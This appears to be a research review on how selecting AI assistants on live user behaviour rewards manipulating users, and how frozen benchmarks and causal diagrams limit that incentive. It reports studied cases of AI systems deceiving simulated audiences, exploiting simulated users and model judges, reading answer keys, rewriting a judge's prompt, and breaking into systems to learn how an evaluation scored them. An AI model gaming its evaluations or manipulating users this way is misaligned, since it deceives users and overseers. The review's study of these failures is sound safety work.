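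The X result fits the stateful model, in which today's data depend partly on earlier versions of the system. It also means that an experiment that only switches a system off can underestimate its influence. But none of these experiments measured whether users engaged more because their views had changed. If they didn't, a feed algorithm is not rewarded for changing those views. It may change politics as a side effect of showing whatever holds attention.

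### How strong the evidence is

Krueger's experiments are toy models. They show that adding an outer loop can make learners respond to an incentive that the same learners otherwise ignored. Because every part of the setup is known, researchers can also identify the mechanism. The experiments do not show how often this happens in practice, because their designers built in the opportunity.

Williams, Eshuijs and their colleagues ran simulations. They used real models, and the results have held up across different model families and two training methods. But the ratings come from other language models, so the rates of harm shouldn't be read as forecasts. The failure of general safety benchmarks to detect harm aimed at a few users probably does carry over to real use, because it depends much less on how realistic the ratings are.

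The GPT-4o update involved real users and a real release decision, so it is stronger evidence than any simulation that a live test can favour a faulty version. Because it is a single incident, it is weak evidence about the cause.

The feed studies are the only randomized field trials of a system already in use, so they provide the most reliable evidence on whether people change. They found large effects on behaviour that the platforms measure, such as time spent, and small or no effects on most political attitudes. But the posts came from other people, and no outer loop was rewriting the system from week to week. These trials can't show whether an assistant that answers each user individually has more or less influence than a feed.

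## When a frozen benchmark removes the reward for influence

A frozen benchmark can remove the reward for influencing users, but a model that influences them may still be selected. If OpenAI had chosen between its GPT-4o versions on offline tests alone, the flattering version could not have gained anything from people who enjoyed the flattery, because no users take part in those tests. Its offline results generally looked good, though, so OpenAI might have released it anyway.

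### Why influence cannot raise a frozen score

Apart from luck, a candidate's score on a frozen benchmark depends only on its answers to the stored cases. Changing how the candidate affects its users after release would not change the score if those answers stayed the same.

This holds however good the search is. In Krueger's experiments, the incentive to influence the environment was present but hidden from short-sighted learners, and an outer loop revealed it. A frozen score contains no such incentive for a search to reveal. A search over 10,000 candidates, or a coding agent that understood users perfectly, would only improve performance on the stored cases.

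### Following the arrows

Drawing the same argument as a *causal influence diagram* makes it easier to check for a particular system. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the diagram as a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. One kind of node stands for a choice, another for the score the chooser wants to raise, and the rest for everything else that matters. An arrow means one thing directly affects another. An arrow into a choice shows what the chooser knows when choosing.

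The chooser has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if it can change its score by way of X. Formally, for every optimal way of choosing, and given what the chooser knows, there is an alternative choice d with

E[ U_{X_d} ] ≠ E[ U ]

U is the score under the optimal choice. U_{X_d} is the score if X took the value it would have under d and everything else stayed the same.

In the helpdesk example, let X be the users' skill at describing faults. Candidate D has the best live score, 85%. If D gave the same answers but its users had the skills they would have had under A, it would score 80%. The live score therefore gives an incentive to control users' skills. Candidate C has the best frozen score, 83%. That score would be the same if C's users had received D's lessons, because the stored tickets would not change.

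Everitt and colleagues prove that nobody needs to calculate these scores to rule an incentive out. A diagram with one choice allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path, which follows the arrows forwards, runs from the choice through X to the score. Under live selection, the helpdesk has two such paths:

- choice of pipeline → replies → live score
- choice of pipeline → replies → users → tickets that arrive → live score

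Under frozen selection, only one of the two paths that start at the choice reaches the score:

- choice of pipeline → answers to stored tickets → frozen score
- choice of pipeline → replies after release → users

An agent has an incentive to control something only if its choices can affect that thing and that thing affects its objective. *Incentives from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who cares about his grass and would like to control the weather, but cannot because his choices don't affect it. Selection on a frozen benchmark lacks the second link, since the pipeline affects users but users don't affect its score.

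A missing path is much stronger evidence than a path, because it rules out an incentive however large the effects are. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, and that incentive may be tiny, like the one in the coin example. Everitt and colleagues say that their criteria cannot compare the strength of incentives, and that the person who draws the diagram must already know the causal relationships.

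Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender that chooses posts for a user. If its score is the number of real clicks, the posts can affect the score by changing the user's opinions. Emotional users may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up emotion could raise the score. Everitt and colleagues propose scoring the recommender on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changes in the user's opinions then no longer affect the score, but the choice of posts still does, so the recommender should still offer posts that the user wants.

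The criterion can also show where in a longer process an incentive stops. *MONA* (2025) uses it to compare two ways of training an agent that works in steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to control the state after its current action and all later states. The paper's method rewards each step separately, so the incentive covers only the rewards for that step and the state right after the action.

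### Would the choice change if users reacted differently?

People can leave arrows out of a diagram. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test that relies on experiments instead. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe is not, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

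Their simplest example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gives the mouse a 70% chance of the cheese (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gives 30%. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the move will go left. This change shows that it was going right to get the cheese.

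The same test applies to the helpdesk's outer loop. In the original example, live selection picks D. If users never reacted to the assistant, A, B and D would each score 80% live, and live selection would pick C, which scores 83%. Live selection's choice changes when users' reactions change, so by this definition the live loop is an agent with respect to users. Frozen selection picks C in both cases, so the frozen loop is not an agent with respect to users.

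The frozen loop is still an agent with respect to its benchmark, because it would choose a different pipeline if the team changed the scoring rule to reward short answers. A team could run the same kind of test with simulated users by repeating the whole search under two different rules for how they react. If the chosen pipelines consistently differ more between the two rules than between repeated runs under the same rule, the selection depends on influence over users, even if nobody has found how.

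The test usually gives a different answer for the released pipeline than for the search. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Likewise, they say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once its weights are frozen, while the training process that produced it is. A pipeline selected offline would then not be an agent with respect to its users, either on its own or together with its outer loop.

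This is less clear for pipelines built on language models, because a model with frozen weights can still change its behaviour when its instructions or the conversation change. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested frontier models on six tasks and found that they responded to incentives in some of them. The average response was 0.250 in a bargaining task and 0.181 in a committee task, where the incentive was part of how the task worked. The paper treats anything below 0.10 as no real response and concludes that stating an incentive in the prompt is not enough. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an incentive outside the agent's decision problem has no effect on behaviour, however it is described. A support assistant chosen offline could therefore still adapt to its users if its live task gave it something to gain from them, such as ending a long job by persuading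 the customer to drop the request. The frozen benchmark would neither have rewarded this behaviour nor tested for it.

The answer also depends on where the modeller draws the boundary of the agent. Kenton and colleagues discuss a design in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor chooses actions based on those predictions. If a diagram treats only the critic as an agent, the state of the world does not lie on a path to its score, and the system seems to have no incentive to control the world. But the two components together clearly do act to influence the world, and a coarser diagram that treats them as one agent shows this. A pipeline has many more than two components, so a team should draw the diagram for the whole selection process, including any choice that people make at the end.

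### Advice that gains nothing from being followed

A helpdesk assistant mostly gives advice, which helps only if customers follow it. Drexler argues that a developer can optimize advice for the results it would have if followed, without optimizing it to win acceptance. Some writers had proposed "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, as safer than systems that act. Drexler replies that an oracle still affects the world through what its clients do. If developers optimize its advice to produce results, they also optimize it to get clients to act, and the oracle may learn to distort the costs and risks.

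His alternative is to optimize the results on the condition that the client follows the advice. Write a(x) for the chance that a customer follows advice x, and v(x) for the chance that the advice works when followed. If the problem never goes away by itself, the two objectives are

results: a(x) · v(x)

results if followed: v(x)

Suppose reinstalling a driver fixes a printer 90% of the time (all numbers here are invented). Half the customers follow this advice when the assistant words it plainly, and 90% follow it when the assistant adds a false warning that their files are at risk. If the score is the share of customers whose printers get fixed, the plain version gets 45% and the version with the warning gets 81%. If the score is how often the advice works when followed, both get 90%, so the false warning doesn't raise the score.

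Drexler also suggests that an adviser should offer several options with their likely costs, benefits and risks. A developer can then improve each option without pushing the client towards any of them.

The argument rests on his statement that the expected value of an outcome, given an action, does not depend on how likely the action is. That is true if persuasion changes only how many people act, but it can also change which people act. Suppose 60 of 100 customers are experienced and succeed with the driver 95% of the time, while the 40 beginners succeed 50% of the time. If the instructions are clear and everyone follows them, 77% of customers succeed. If the instructions are full of jargon and the beginners give up, 57 of the 60 who follow them succeed, or 95%. A team that measured "success among customers who followed the advice" on live data would choose the instructions full of jargon.

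This is the same missing-tickets problem as with candidate B, so Drexler's objective works best offline. An engineer can carry out the advice on every stored case, whether or not the customer would have followed it. Acceptance is then fixed at 100%, so the wording can no longer affect the score through the customer's decision.

### What the argument needs

The guarantee holds only if four conditions do. Each of them removes an arrow that would otherwise reconnect users to the score.

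1. *Fixed cases.* The team collects the cases before the comparison starts, and no candidate's deployment can change them. If the team refreshes the cases after each release, the released version helps to choose the test for its successors.
2. *Labels that do not record persuasion.* The scoring information mᵢ should state whether an answer is right, or what a user wanted beforehand. If it records which answers past users accepted or liked, the benchmark rewards whatever won them over.
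3. *A scorer that the candidate cannot affect.* The score has to depend on the answers, but the answers must not change the rule that scores them. If a candidate can edit the scoring code, or talk a language model that acts as judge into a high mark, it no longer has to solve the cases.
4. *No later selection on live results.* The team must not run an A/B test on the finalists and release the winner. If it does, the final choice again depends on users, although the frozen tests have limited what it can choose from.

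The second condition is the easiest to miss. Kenton and colleagues show why with Everitt's recommender. Developers commonly build a click model from past user data. For example, if an older recommender made readers angry and they then clicked on more angry posts, the click model would have learned that making readers angry leads to more clicks. If people had reacted differently to the posts they saw, the past data, the click model and the new recommender's choice of posts would all be different. By the test for agents, the recommender then influences users in a goal-directed way, although the original diagram has no path through their later opinions.

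Everitt and colleagues had partly allowed for this. They say the model must predict what the *original* user would click, as if earlier posts had not affected the user's opinions, and they suggest training it on posts offered one at a time. But the diagram alone doesn't show which kind of model a team has built. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path criterion is reliable only if the rules for everything except the choice are independent of one another. In particular, the rule for calculating the score must not depend on how users react to the system.

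The fourth condition covers more than A/B tests. Drexler warns that if developers succeed according to demand for their systems' output, competition will favour seductive advice, just as it favours news that attracts attention whether or not it is true. Even if every firm selected its pipelines offline, the market would still select the firms whose assistants draw people back. Drexler also expects developers to upgrade the components of AI services from "aggregated application experience", meaning data from live use. Whether that breaks the condition depends on which data they use. Fixing a crash from a bug report is fairly harmless, but counting returning customers gives developers a live score to select on.

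A team can check most of these conditions by looking at how it selects pipelines, without having to understand the models inside them.

### Influence without a reward

Even if all four conditions hold, the released pipeline will still change people. Everitt and colleagues note that their definition leaves out side effects, which can occur when every optimal choice changes a variable in a particular way although that variable has no effect on the score. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses similar diagrams to define intention. Its definition also requires that an outcome help the agent achieve its goal, so an agent can cause other outcomes without intending them.

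Whether side effects matter depends on what they affect. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) distinguish two ways a part of the world can be vulnerable. It is *manipulable* if deliberate action can easily cause harm there, and *unstable* if harm can easily happen without anyone aiming for it. Their example of something manipulable but stable is a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. They also compare security, which protects against attackers, with safety, which protects against accidents. Making people type "Delete my_repo" before deleting a software project prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker.

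Removing the reward for influence protects people where they are manipulable but stable, meaning that a system could influence them by trying but is unlikely to do so by accident. For example, a clever assistant could trick customers into revealing their passwords, but one that is only trying to fix printers is unlikely to get them by accident. A student's habit of working problems out alone is probably unstable. A tutoring assistant that gives complete, correct answers may weaken it even if no one scores the assistant on how dependent its students become. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political beliefs may be relatively stable, since people meet influences from many directions.

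They tested the distinction in Krueger's simulated news site, where readers become more interested in whatever topics they see. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed readers' interests somewhat. A more accurate recommender changed them faster, because it showed people the same topics more often. Training objectives that removed the incentive to change readers' interests (covered in a later section) slowed the change without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it.

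The accurate recommender is the more worrying case, because the benchmark rewards a quality that brings influence with it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content would also be radicalizing. Selecting for interest will then select for radicalization, even though the user's later views have no effect on the score. They credit Armstrong and Gorman with the underlying observation that a system may systematically influence something statistically related to its score even when it has no incentive to control that thing.

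The size of this effect depends on the correlation between score and influence across candidates. If both are normally distributed, the best of 20 candidates will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on the frozen score. With a correlation of 0.3, it will also have about 0.56 standard deviations more influence than the average candidate. For example, long and confident answers might do better on stored tickets and also make customers more dependent on the assistant. Frozen selection would then favour a candidate that makes customers dependent, but only because its style raises the score, since the dependence itself does not. If the correlation were negative, selection would reduce influence.

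A pipeline can also inherit a tendency to influence users from its model. An outer loop that edits prompts and tools usually takes its model from another company, which may have trained it on users' ratings. If a helpdesk team had built its assistant on GPT-4o in late April 2025, all its candidates might have flattered customers to some extent, whatever the team's benchmark measured. The incentive to flatter would have come from OpenAI's training rather than the team's own selection, so a diagram of the team's outer loop would not include it. Selecting on a frozen benchmark could remove the flattery only if the benchmark contained cases that penalize it, and the general sycophancy benchmarks in Williams's experiments often missed much worse behaviour.

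Farquhar and colleagues say that one example is enough to prove a system unstable, but that proving stability is an open problem and probably always a matter of degree. A team that wants to know whether its assistant makes customers dependent therefore has to watch real customers after release. If the team withdraws pipelines that do harm, it is selecting on live results again, though in a limited way. This veto doesn't reward influence in general, but it leaves in place any influence the monitoring misses.

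## How influence can get back into offline selection

A frozen benchmark removes the reward for influence only while its four conditions hold. A team can break them without noticing, usually for sensible reasons. Tests are more useful when they predict how a product will do, and when they resemble what users ask this month.

### Labels that record what people did

Meta has an offline test whose labels come from users' behaviour, and it has compared the results with an unusually large number of live experiments. A live test of its AI assistant takes seven days to show an effect on engagement, and teams have more candidates than test slots. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, describe how they decide which candidates deserve a slot:

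1. They trained a language model as a classifier on logged conversations. The label was 1 if the user started a new session within six hours of the old one ending, and 0 otherwise.
2. They built 4,832 fixed cases from real conversations. Each case stops at a user's message, and the assistant's original reply is missing.
3. Each candidate writes the missing replies. The classifier scores them, and the candidate's average minus that of the current version gives a raw score.
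4. A formula turns the raw score into a predicted change in live engagement. It is a weighted sum of four quantities. One is the raw score, and another records whether the candidate's model belongs to a higher, lower or equal capability tier. The researchers tried 32 versions of the formula on past live experiments, kept one and froze it.

This is a frozen benchmark, because nothing a candidate does after release can change its score.

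The study covers 489 comparisons from 27 live experiments. Some of the first 286 had helped to develop the formula, so the fairest test is the last 113, from eight later experiments. In each comparison the formula predicts a rise, predicts a fall or makes no call. It made 75 calls on the 113. The live experiments found 68 significant changes, and 58 of the calls matched one. *Precision* is the share of calls that were right, 58 of 75 or 77.3%. *Recall* is the share of live changes that the calls caught, 58 of 68 or 85.3%. F1 combines them and is high only if both are high:

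F1 = 2 × correct calls / (all calls + live changes) = 2 × 58 / (75 + 68) = 81.1%

The raw score made 72 calls, of which 24 were right and 31 pointed in the wrong direction, so its F1 was 34.3%.

| Comparisons | F1 of the raw score | F1 of the full formula |
|---|---|---|
| All 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% |
| 35 between different model tiers | 3.0% | 97.1% |
| 78 within one model tier | 63.0% | 66.7% |

Most of the gain comes from knowing the model tier. In an earlier batch of 90 comparisons, the classifier predicted higher engagement for 22 candidates from a different tier, and all 22 had lower engagement live. The tier term alone corrected all 22 predictions. However, Meta uses the test to choose among saved versions of a model in training and among system prompts, and most of those comparisons are within one tier. There the formula got 25 of 42 calls right and none of the others predicted the wrong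 direction, but it may be no better than the raw score.

This is a moderately good predictor of engagement, but Li and colleagues stress that engagement is not the same as user welfare. Their label is the same whether a user came back because the assistant helped or because it didn't. They therefore leave launch decisions to live experiments and human reviewers. But the live experiments also measure engagement, so only the reviewers could stop a candidate that brings people back for a bad reason.

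Making the test more accurate would make this worse. Let ρ be the correlation between the offline score and live engagement across candidates, and r the correlation between live engagement and some unwelcome influence, such as making users dependent. If the offline score is related to the influence only through engagement, the correlation between those two is ρ × r. By the earlier calculation for the best of 20 candidates, with all three quantities normally distributed, the winner has on average about

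1.87 × ρ × r

standard deviations more influence than the average candidate. Take r = 0.5. A poor test with ρ = 0.3 then selects for 0.28 standard deviations of extra influence, a good one with ρ = 0.9 selects for 0.84, and a live test of engagement selects for 0.93. The good test passes on nine tenths of the pressure that a live test would apply. It also passes on nine tenths of the pressure towards whatever makes users come back for good reasons, and the score can't separate the two. Choosing the formula by how well it matches past live experiments pushes ρ up.

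The classifier's limits offer some protection. It scores replies to stored messages by what brought people back to earlier assistants, so it would have difficulty detecting a trick that no earlier assistant used or a habit that takes months to form.

A team can test such a classifier by writing a few hundred pairs of replies with the same content, then adding a compliment, or a hint about a further tip that the user must ask for, to one reply in each pair. If the classifier scores the altered replies higher, selection will favour compliments and hints. Labels that record whether the user's problem was solved would remove most of the incentive, but they cost more to collect than counts of returning users.

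### Simulated users and model judges

Resolving a helpdesk ticket often takes a conversation, so a frozen benchmark for these tickets needs a simulated customer. Developers usually use another language model for this. Releasing a pipeline can't change the simulated customer, but within each case the candidate's messages affect what the customer does, and that can decide the score.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences in three markets. In the sales market, a model wrote competing pitches for an electronics product, and 20 customers simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, each with its own biography, chose between the pitches. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that the majority preferred. The elections market used statements from political candidates, and the social media market used posts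 about news stories. The prompts told the models to stay truthful.

The table gives the results for the version of the training in which the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

| Market | Model | Wins against its untrained self | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
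| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Success and deception rose together in five of the six rows. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentions the material.

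The paper's headline figures make the effect look larger. It reports 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. The sales figure is 6.3 points of win rate above an even 50%, and the deception figure is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The two figures also come from different training methods, and the method that gained 6.3 points raised misleading pitches by only 5.7%. The election figures, 4.9% more votes and 22.3% more disinformation, come from different models. The social media figures, 7.5% more engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single run, and that rise in disinformation is the only increase in the table that is large in absolute terms.

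El and Zou repeated their experiments with simulated users described by age, income and similar facts. Misleading sales pitches and populist language increased again. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly. How well deception works therefore depends on who the simulated users are.

The persuasion carried over to people. Human raters preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained version's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But they judged only the descriptions. A real buyer might find out that the case isn't silicone and return it, and El and Zou note that real users could penalize made-up claims in this way.

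A candidate can also exploit the quirks of one simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained a customer-service agent with the model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer, once with a customer whose wording hardly varied and once with a more varied one. The agent trained on the predictable customer earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner. But when a different model, GPT-4.1, played the customer on retail tasks, that agent's score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply, while its score with the original customer stayed high. The agent trained on the varied customer had no such drop and eventually scored higher.

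The reward in that experiment was objective because it depended on whether the shop's database ended up in the right state. But the customer still controlled the score, because it supplied the information the agent needed. The researchers think the agent had learned phrasings that drew extra hints from DeepSeek. The falling score fits that explanation, but it would also fit an agent that had grown used to one customer's style.

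Standard simulated customers also tend to comply too readily. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) reviews evidence of this, and evidence that agents score much lower with more realistic simulated customers. *OdysSim* (2026) found that some leading assistant models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were among the weakest at behaving like real users, which fits their helpful and agreeable manner. Suppose a support assistant learns to talk customers out of their refunds. An agreeable simulated customer will give in, and if the benchmark counts a closed conversation as a success, the assistant's score goes up.

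Model judges have similar weaknesses. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on months of automatic prompt optimization for contract review, legal compliance and code quality. The judges gave too much credit for tidy names and descriptive comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the code runs. In Wahi's system, the component that writes the edits keeps a record of a judge's objections to its earlier drafts, and he warns that it can end up satisfying the judge instead of improving results on the task. A judge can also be more reliable on some qualities than on others. *SkillChain* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that revises its own skills. The judge in that system agreed with people more than 90% of the time on three qualities and 64% of the time on a fourth.

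The easiest check, as in the retail experiment, is to rescore the winning candidate with a simulated user or judge that the search never used. A large drop in score is a sign of exploitation. This won't catch flattery that works on every model, so people still need to read a sample of conversations. Wahi adds a rule that a mechanical check can overrule a judge's approval, but a judge can never overrule a mechanical check.

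### Benchmarks and memories that follow the release

Old test cases stop resembling what users ask, so teams replace them with recent ones from production logs, which the deployed version of the pipeline has influenced.

Suppose the helpdesk team releases candidate B, the tiresome one, after a tie-break with A and D. The next benchmark, drawn from B's logs, contains only half as many hard tickets, so B's frozen score rises from 80% to its live score of 84.4%. If candidate C is proposed now, it scores 86.1%, which reduces its lead over B from 3 points on the old tickets to 1.7 on the new ones. A team that replaces a pipeline only for a gain of at least two points would reject C and keep B.

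A mediocre released version can also avoid being replaced because users bring it easier requests. Hannah Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives the example of two assistants that write emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the first succeeds on 30% of difficult ones and the second on 70%. The second also writes better routine emails, so more of its users come back with difficult requests. If 100 users start with a routine email, the first assistant then gets 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, while the second gets 10 routine and 80 difficult. Averaged over the two rounds, the better assistant has the lower live success rate, 81.1% against 86.7%.

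The better assistant scores higher on stored requests, but the size of its lead depends on which assistant's logs they come from. On the 190 requests sent to the weaker assistant, the better one scores 88.9% and the weaker one 86.8%, a difference of four requests. On the 190 sent to the better one, the scores are 81.6% and 64.7%. If the weaker assistant is in use, a benchmark built from its logs contains almost none of the requests on which the other is better. Repeated retraining has a similar effect, because each model is trained on data that the previous model influenced.

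A candidate gains no advantage from a refresh before its release, because it hasn't yet shaped any logs. It gains one later, when the team compares the released version with its rivals on logs that version has shaped and decides whether to keep it. To detect the problem, a team can keep the old cases and score the current version on both those and the new ones. If the score rises only on the new cases, the requests have changed and the pipeline hasn't improved. Hannah Li recommends reporting the mix of requests and the success rate for each type of task, which would reveal the missing hard tickets and difficult emails.

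Between releases, some pipelines rewrite their own prompts or memory from live use. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents with a memory of past actions and the feedback on them. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a stored history and a new request. One customer-service agent had learned that refunds earn good ratings, and it began to offer refunds that nobody had asked for. A medical agent had learned that reassurance is well received, and it suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models of the time did what had earned the best feedback before, at the expense of the user or the company.

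The researchers wrote these histories by hand so that good ratings conflicted with good service, so the 60% is not an estimate for real deployments. They report similar results when the memory built up over simulated conversations. In another experiment, a coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before it started collecting lessons from its software repairs, and 54.4% afterwards. Nobody had rated those repairs, so a memory can change an agent's behaviour even without user feedback.

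A pipeline's memory changes with use, so a frozen benchmark that starts every case with an empty memory doesn't test the pipeline as it is after a month. A team could treat every rewritten prompt or memory as a new candidate, saving the live memory each week and running the benchmark with and without it. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes the same failure and proposes a separate language model to supervise the agent as it changes. That could help, but the supervisor is another model judge, which the agent may learn to satisfy.

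### People and markets

A company may select every pipeline offline but still review its products each quarter and drop those that users abandoned. That review is also an outer loop, run by people. Some teams state openly what they select for. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes repeatedly improving a chat model in public use, with engagement breadth and depth as the main measures of success in live tests. SkillChain's live measures include how long people stay on a reply and how many return within seven days.

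People can also select the tests. If a benchmark's winners keep doing poorly with live users, sensible engineers will replace the benchmark, and after several rounds they will have kept the tests whose winners do well with users. Meta did this deliberately, in one step, when it chose among 32 formulas.

An example with invented numbers illustrates Drexler's warning about competition. Suppose ten firms have equal shares, all select offline, and one ends up with a flattering assistant by accident. It loses 8% of its customers each month, while the others lose 12%. New customers replace the lost ones and choose assistants in proportion to their popularity. The flattering assistant's share grows from 10% to about 22% in two years and 43% in four. The result would be the same if the assistant kept its customers by being better, which is how markets usually work.

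Both of these loops are slow and have few versions to choose from, so they probably find less than a search through thousands of replies would. El and Zou's simulated sellers learned from a thousand products at a time, while a firm may release a new assistant a few times a year. But firms soon copy features that work for their competitors.

The simplest check inside a company is to list, before each release, the live results that can lead to its withdrawal. The list would include complaints about harm but not falling usage. Firms can't stop the market from rewarding flattery, but an outside group could test the most popular assistants every year to see whether those that survive are becoming more flattering. El and Zou think stronger governance is necessary, along with incentives that make firms answer for the harm they cause to society.

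### Candidates that act on the test environment

An agent with tools can sometimes reach the system that scores it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into a real company's systems during a security evaluation in July, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

Less dramatic cases are probably more common. Wahi found agents that passed 100% of their tests by reading stored answer keys in their environment, although their true success rate was 68%. In another case, which involved no break-in, an optimizer rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5 and kept the version whose ratings were closest to the reference ratings. One version replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder, so the judge produced text without ratings and the test software filled in a 3 for every quality. Those 3s happened to be closer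 to the reference ratings than the judge's own scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the optimizer chose the placeholder version.

Wahi's remedies are mostly mechanical. Agents run in a sealed environment without the answer keys, no component can both propose a change and apply it, and a separate set of cases stays hidden from the search. He also plants *canary cases*, which an agent can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. His test suites have only 9 to 100 cases each, but passing even one canary is enough to reveal it.

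### Which routes have the best evidence

The evidence is strongest for candidates that act on the test environment. Developers have caught real systems doing this, as Cursor did when it found two cheats in its simulated training. But most of these cases involve cheating on a task and have little to do with influence over users.

Influence can also get back in through simulated users and model judges. The retail experiment compared the same agent with two different customers, and El and Zou checked their persuasion result on people. Williams's chatbots had earlier learned to exploit simulated users who gave ratings. It is uncertain how often this happens with the simulated users that companies use.

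Labels from user behaviour rank third. Meta's experiments provide good evidence from real use that a fixed test can predict engagement. Nobody has shown that an assistant chosen this way manipulates its users more, so the claim about manipulation rests on the arithmetic above and an assumed r.

The evidence on memories that learn from live feedback comes from laboratory cases written to provoke the problem. The evidence on benchmarks refreshed from logs is mostly theory and worked examples. Few would doubt that selection by people and markets also lets influence back in, but the evidence about the size of that effect is the weakest of the three. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update is the clearest case of people choosing a release that users liked too much, and there is no comparable study of a whole market.

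These routes aren't ordered by how much harm they could do. A pipeline selected with a stolen answer key usually disappoints its users, and someone notices. A label that rewards return visits is harder to catch, because the pipeline it selects looks successful both offline and live.

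## What frozen selection gives up

Teams add live data back into their benchmarks because selecting on a fixed test sometimes leads them to the wrong pipeline. The test can predict real use poorly, it can miss behaviour that appears only when people take part, and its scores don't reflect whether a pipeline changes users in ways they welcome.

A benchmark that overrates every candidate by 20 points predicts live scores poorly but still ranks the best candidate first. The loss from frozen selection is the live result of the best candidate minus the live result of the candidate that the benchmark picked. Most studies report only the gap between offline and live scores, and a large gap need not mean a large loss.

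### Poor prediction of real use

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right next step for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. 1,298 people in the UK read the scenarios, chose a next step and named the conditions they had in mind.

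The researchers randomly assigned these people to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website. Each group gave 600 answers. The models also did the task alone, given the full text of each scenario.

| Group | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model names one while talking with a person | Relevant conditions in the person's answer (average, 95% interval) |
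|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| No assigned chatbot | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Whichever model people used, fewer than 34.5% of their answers named a relevant condition. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The models alone were right about the next step in 48.8% to 64.7% of cases, but people who used them did no better than people who didn't.

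Information was lost in both directions between people and the chatbots. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the person's first message gave only part of the relevant information. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and people were not good at telling which ones were. When two people sent nearly the same description of a bleed around the brain, the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

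A team choosing among the three models by their solo scores on conditions would have picked Llama 3. People with Llama 3 did about as well as people with GPT-4o, so choosing the wrong chatbot would have made little difference. The larger mistake would have been to release any of them for this purpose. A frozen benchmark usually compares pipelines only with each other, so its scores don't show how people would do without one.

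More elaborate fixed tests did not help much. The researchers took 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, on the same conditions as the scenarios. Scores on those questions were largely unrelated to how people did with the same model, and in several cases a benchmark score above 80% corresponded to a human score below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. The simulated patients' performance on a scenario was weakly related to how well people chose the next step, and unrelated to how well people named conditions.

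The trial ran in autumn 2024, and newer models may be better at asking patients the right questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but are unsure whether people will benefit. The participants also only imagined their symptoms, and someone with real chest pain might panic or describe it more fully.

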